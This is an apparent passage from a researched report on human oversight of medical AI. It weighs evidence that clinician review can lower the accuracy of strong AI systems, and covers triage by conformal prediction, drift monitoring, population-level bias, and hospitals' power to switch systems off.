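A hospital can also create some of the separation that van Voorst thinks is missing. Urbanside's lung radiologists made a judgment before opening the AI result, although working in this order did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment. Her argument is more useful as a reason to test clinicians and software together than as a way of assigning responsibility. Even if the decision belongs to a hybrid of doctor and machine, a harmed patient needs to know who will explain it and remedy the harm.

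### When human correction makes care worse

In a JAMA essay published on 14 August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that human oversight could become a source of harm. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, adding a human to correct it is likely to make the results worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

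A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI, corrects 60% of the wrong ones, and changes 5% of the right ones.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Right answers spoiled | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Net change in right answers | +15 | −37 |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns, but the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the clinician corrects, and w the share of right answers that the clinician spoils, review improves accuracy only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. At the 2% error rate, this clinician must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the right answers for review to improve accuracy. Review could still be worthwhile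 here if each correction prevented about four times as much harm as each spoiled answer caused.

The essay cites a 2024 analysis of 106 human-AI experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People who were already better than the AI improved when they used it, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse. The essay gives two reasons for the worse results. Experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and doctors may lose skill as they come to depend on AI. In the formula, distrust raises w and lost skill lowers c.

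Emanuel and his co-authors also list studies in which AI did better than doctors. ChatGPT o3 ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

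Such results may not hold on a ward. A written test case already contains the facts that someone chose to record, whereas Hart had to notice the catheter himself. In the Kenyan trial of 9,691 patients, AI advice improved the notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failure. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it doesn't refute the essay, but it shows that better diagnoses on paper may not be enough to improve patients' health.

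Doctors using AI may also do poorly partly because they are inexperienced with it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that in studies where AI alone did better, many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system. But most of the studies cited in the JAMA essay did not test the newer reasoning models, so they may understate what AI can now do.

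The essay's evidence from real patients includes a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a clear target, and blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, but sepsis care on a crowded ward has neither advantage.

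The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. One co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. The American Medical Association has an interest on the other side and insists that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. The association and the Digital Medicine Society have published a framework that keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgment and for deciding which tasks need human oversight, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

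The essay's central claim applies only where AI is already consistently better than doctors. A hospital would have to establish this for each task on its own patients. It would be careless to remove the doctor from every task because AI did better on some of them, and equally careless to assume that a doctor's signature makes any output safe.

### Dividing the cases

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also wants policymakers to rely less on the clinician as a safeguard, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). By Michigan Law's summary, he argues that clinicians are often unavailable for this role, ineffective at it, or both. He says AI will need alternative structures if it is to help provide good care.

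One alternative is to have people review only some cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software gives a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The software decides when the set has only one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, this has made joint decisions more accurate.

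The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. At 95%, the set can leave out the right answer in up to about 50 of 1,000 cases. For a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers always includes the right one, so the misses would be among the cases that no person reviews. The software can be wrong when it seems most certain, so a hospital would have to check a sample of those cases.

The MASAI trial provides the best clinical evidence for dividing the work between radiologists and AI. Radiologists using the AI procedure found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, though at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a less cautious arrangement for prostate MRI, in which software rules out some scans and sends uncertain ones to a person. The paper is a regulatory case study, so it explains what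 the law would require of such a system but doesn't measure patient outcomes.

A hospital can also limit what the software may do. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, according to Hindustan Times. Clinicians set the targets and limits instead of checking every dose, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

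### A second group of reviewers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In the paper's example, software flags possible bleeding on head CT scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review each flag, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for "drift", a gradual change in the software's performance.

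There is stronger evidence that a dedicated team keeps a system running than that it improves patients' outcomes. Duke's nurses read records and telephoned doctors, and the heart-failure nurse removed patients who did not need a referral. But in the Barnes-Jewish trial, sending alerts to a rapid response team barely changed how many patients went to intensive care. Reviewers also need their own time and authority, and they usually know less about the patient than the person at the bedside. A later audit can improve the system for future patients, but it comes too late to help the patient whose case is audited.

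### Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Local testing has a better record of finding problems than a single clinician does. It showed that Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of septic patients at Michigan, and that the second version needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. A hospital can first run a model without showing clinicians its output, so that its errors don't harm patients.

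But a silent test cannot show how staff will respond. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend also testing users with incorrect advice. A hospital could do this with stored cases, much as researchers did with mammograms, before staff use the tool on patients.

A model that performs well before launch can also get worse afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a model can behave differently without anyone modifying it, because patients, equipment or record-keeping have changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time while its false positives increased. In a separate study, updating a model for acute kidney injury could improve its performance.

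*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* proposes using clinicians' edits, overrides and later actions as evidence too. An override rate alone does not measure oversight, but if it changes suddenly, the hospital could check a sample of cases.

### Errors that one clinician cannot see

The treating clinician has practically no way to detect some errors, even with plenty of time and authority. If both the clinician and the algorithm miss a cancer, for example, another department may diagnose it months later, and someone then has to connect that diagnosis with the earlier scan and the software's output.

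A single doctor may also be unable to detect a gradual decline in a system's accuracy. Suppose an early-warning system used to miss 30% of septic patients and now misses 40%. A doctor who treats ten such patients a year would expect four misses instead of three, and could not tell the extra miss from bad luck. A hospital that treats 500 would expect 200 instead of 150, far more than chance would normally explain. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their data with other hospitals.

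Other errors are not visible in any single case. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used algorithm measured patients' need for care by how much their care had cost, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. A doctor looking at one patient's low score would have had no obvious reason to question it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also point out that a threshold can find more cases and still make care worse if it sends specialists more patients than they can see. The waiting list could keep growing even if every referral were reasonable.

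Individual staff can sometimes suspect such a pattern, as laboratory staff in the UK study did with the AI that read blood cells. Confirming it would take results from many patients, broken down by group, which only the institution or the vendor is likely to have. The institution also needs clinicians to report what its records leave out, since its data might never have shown the catheter in Hart's patient or the cardiac arrests missing from Peter's prediction.

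### The power to switch a system off

A doctor can reject an output for one patient, but the software will produce the next one in the same way, so finding a pattern of errors does little good unless someone can change or stop the system. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide to compliance for healthcare facilities, oversight staff must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a system if necessary. Abulibdeh and colleagues want community-owned bodies that can suspend harmful systems, and would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

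Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest deciding in advance which signs of trouble should lead to action, who is responsible and what they should do. Without such a plan, monitoring has no agreed trigger for action. For example, if accuracy falls for one group of patients, the plan could require the model's owner to restrict its use until someone has investigated.

Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, which shows that a hospital can use this power but not whether patients did better as a result. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that there is still limited evidence that governance of this kind reduces harm to patients. They cite a 2026 review that identified 77 frameworks for healthcare organisations, many of which had limited practical use.

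Switching off a useful tool can also cause harm, especially if staff have come to depend on it. At Urbanside, Dr V finished a report only reluctantly when the AI results failed to load. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after it was introduced than before. A hospital should therefore have staff practise working without the software before it has to be switched off.
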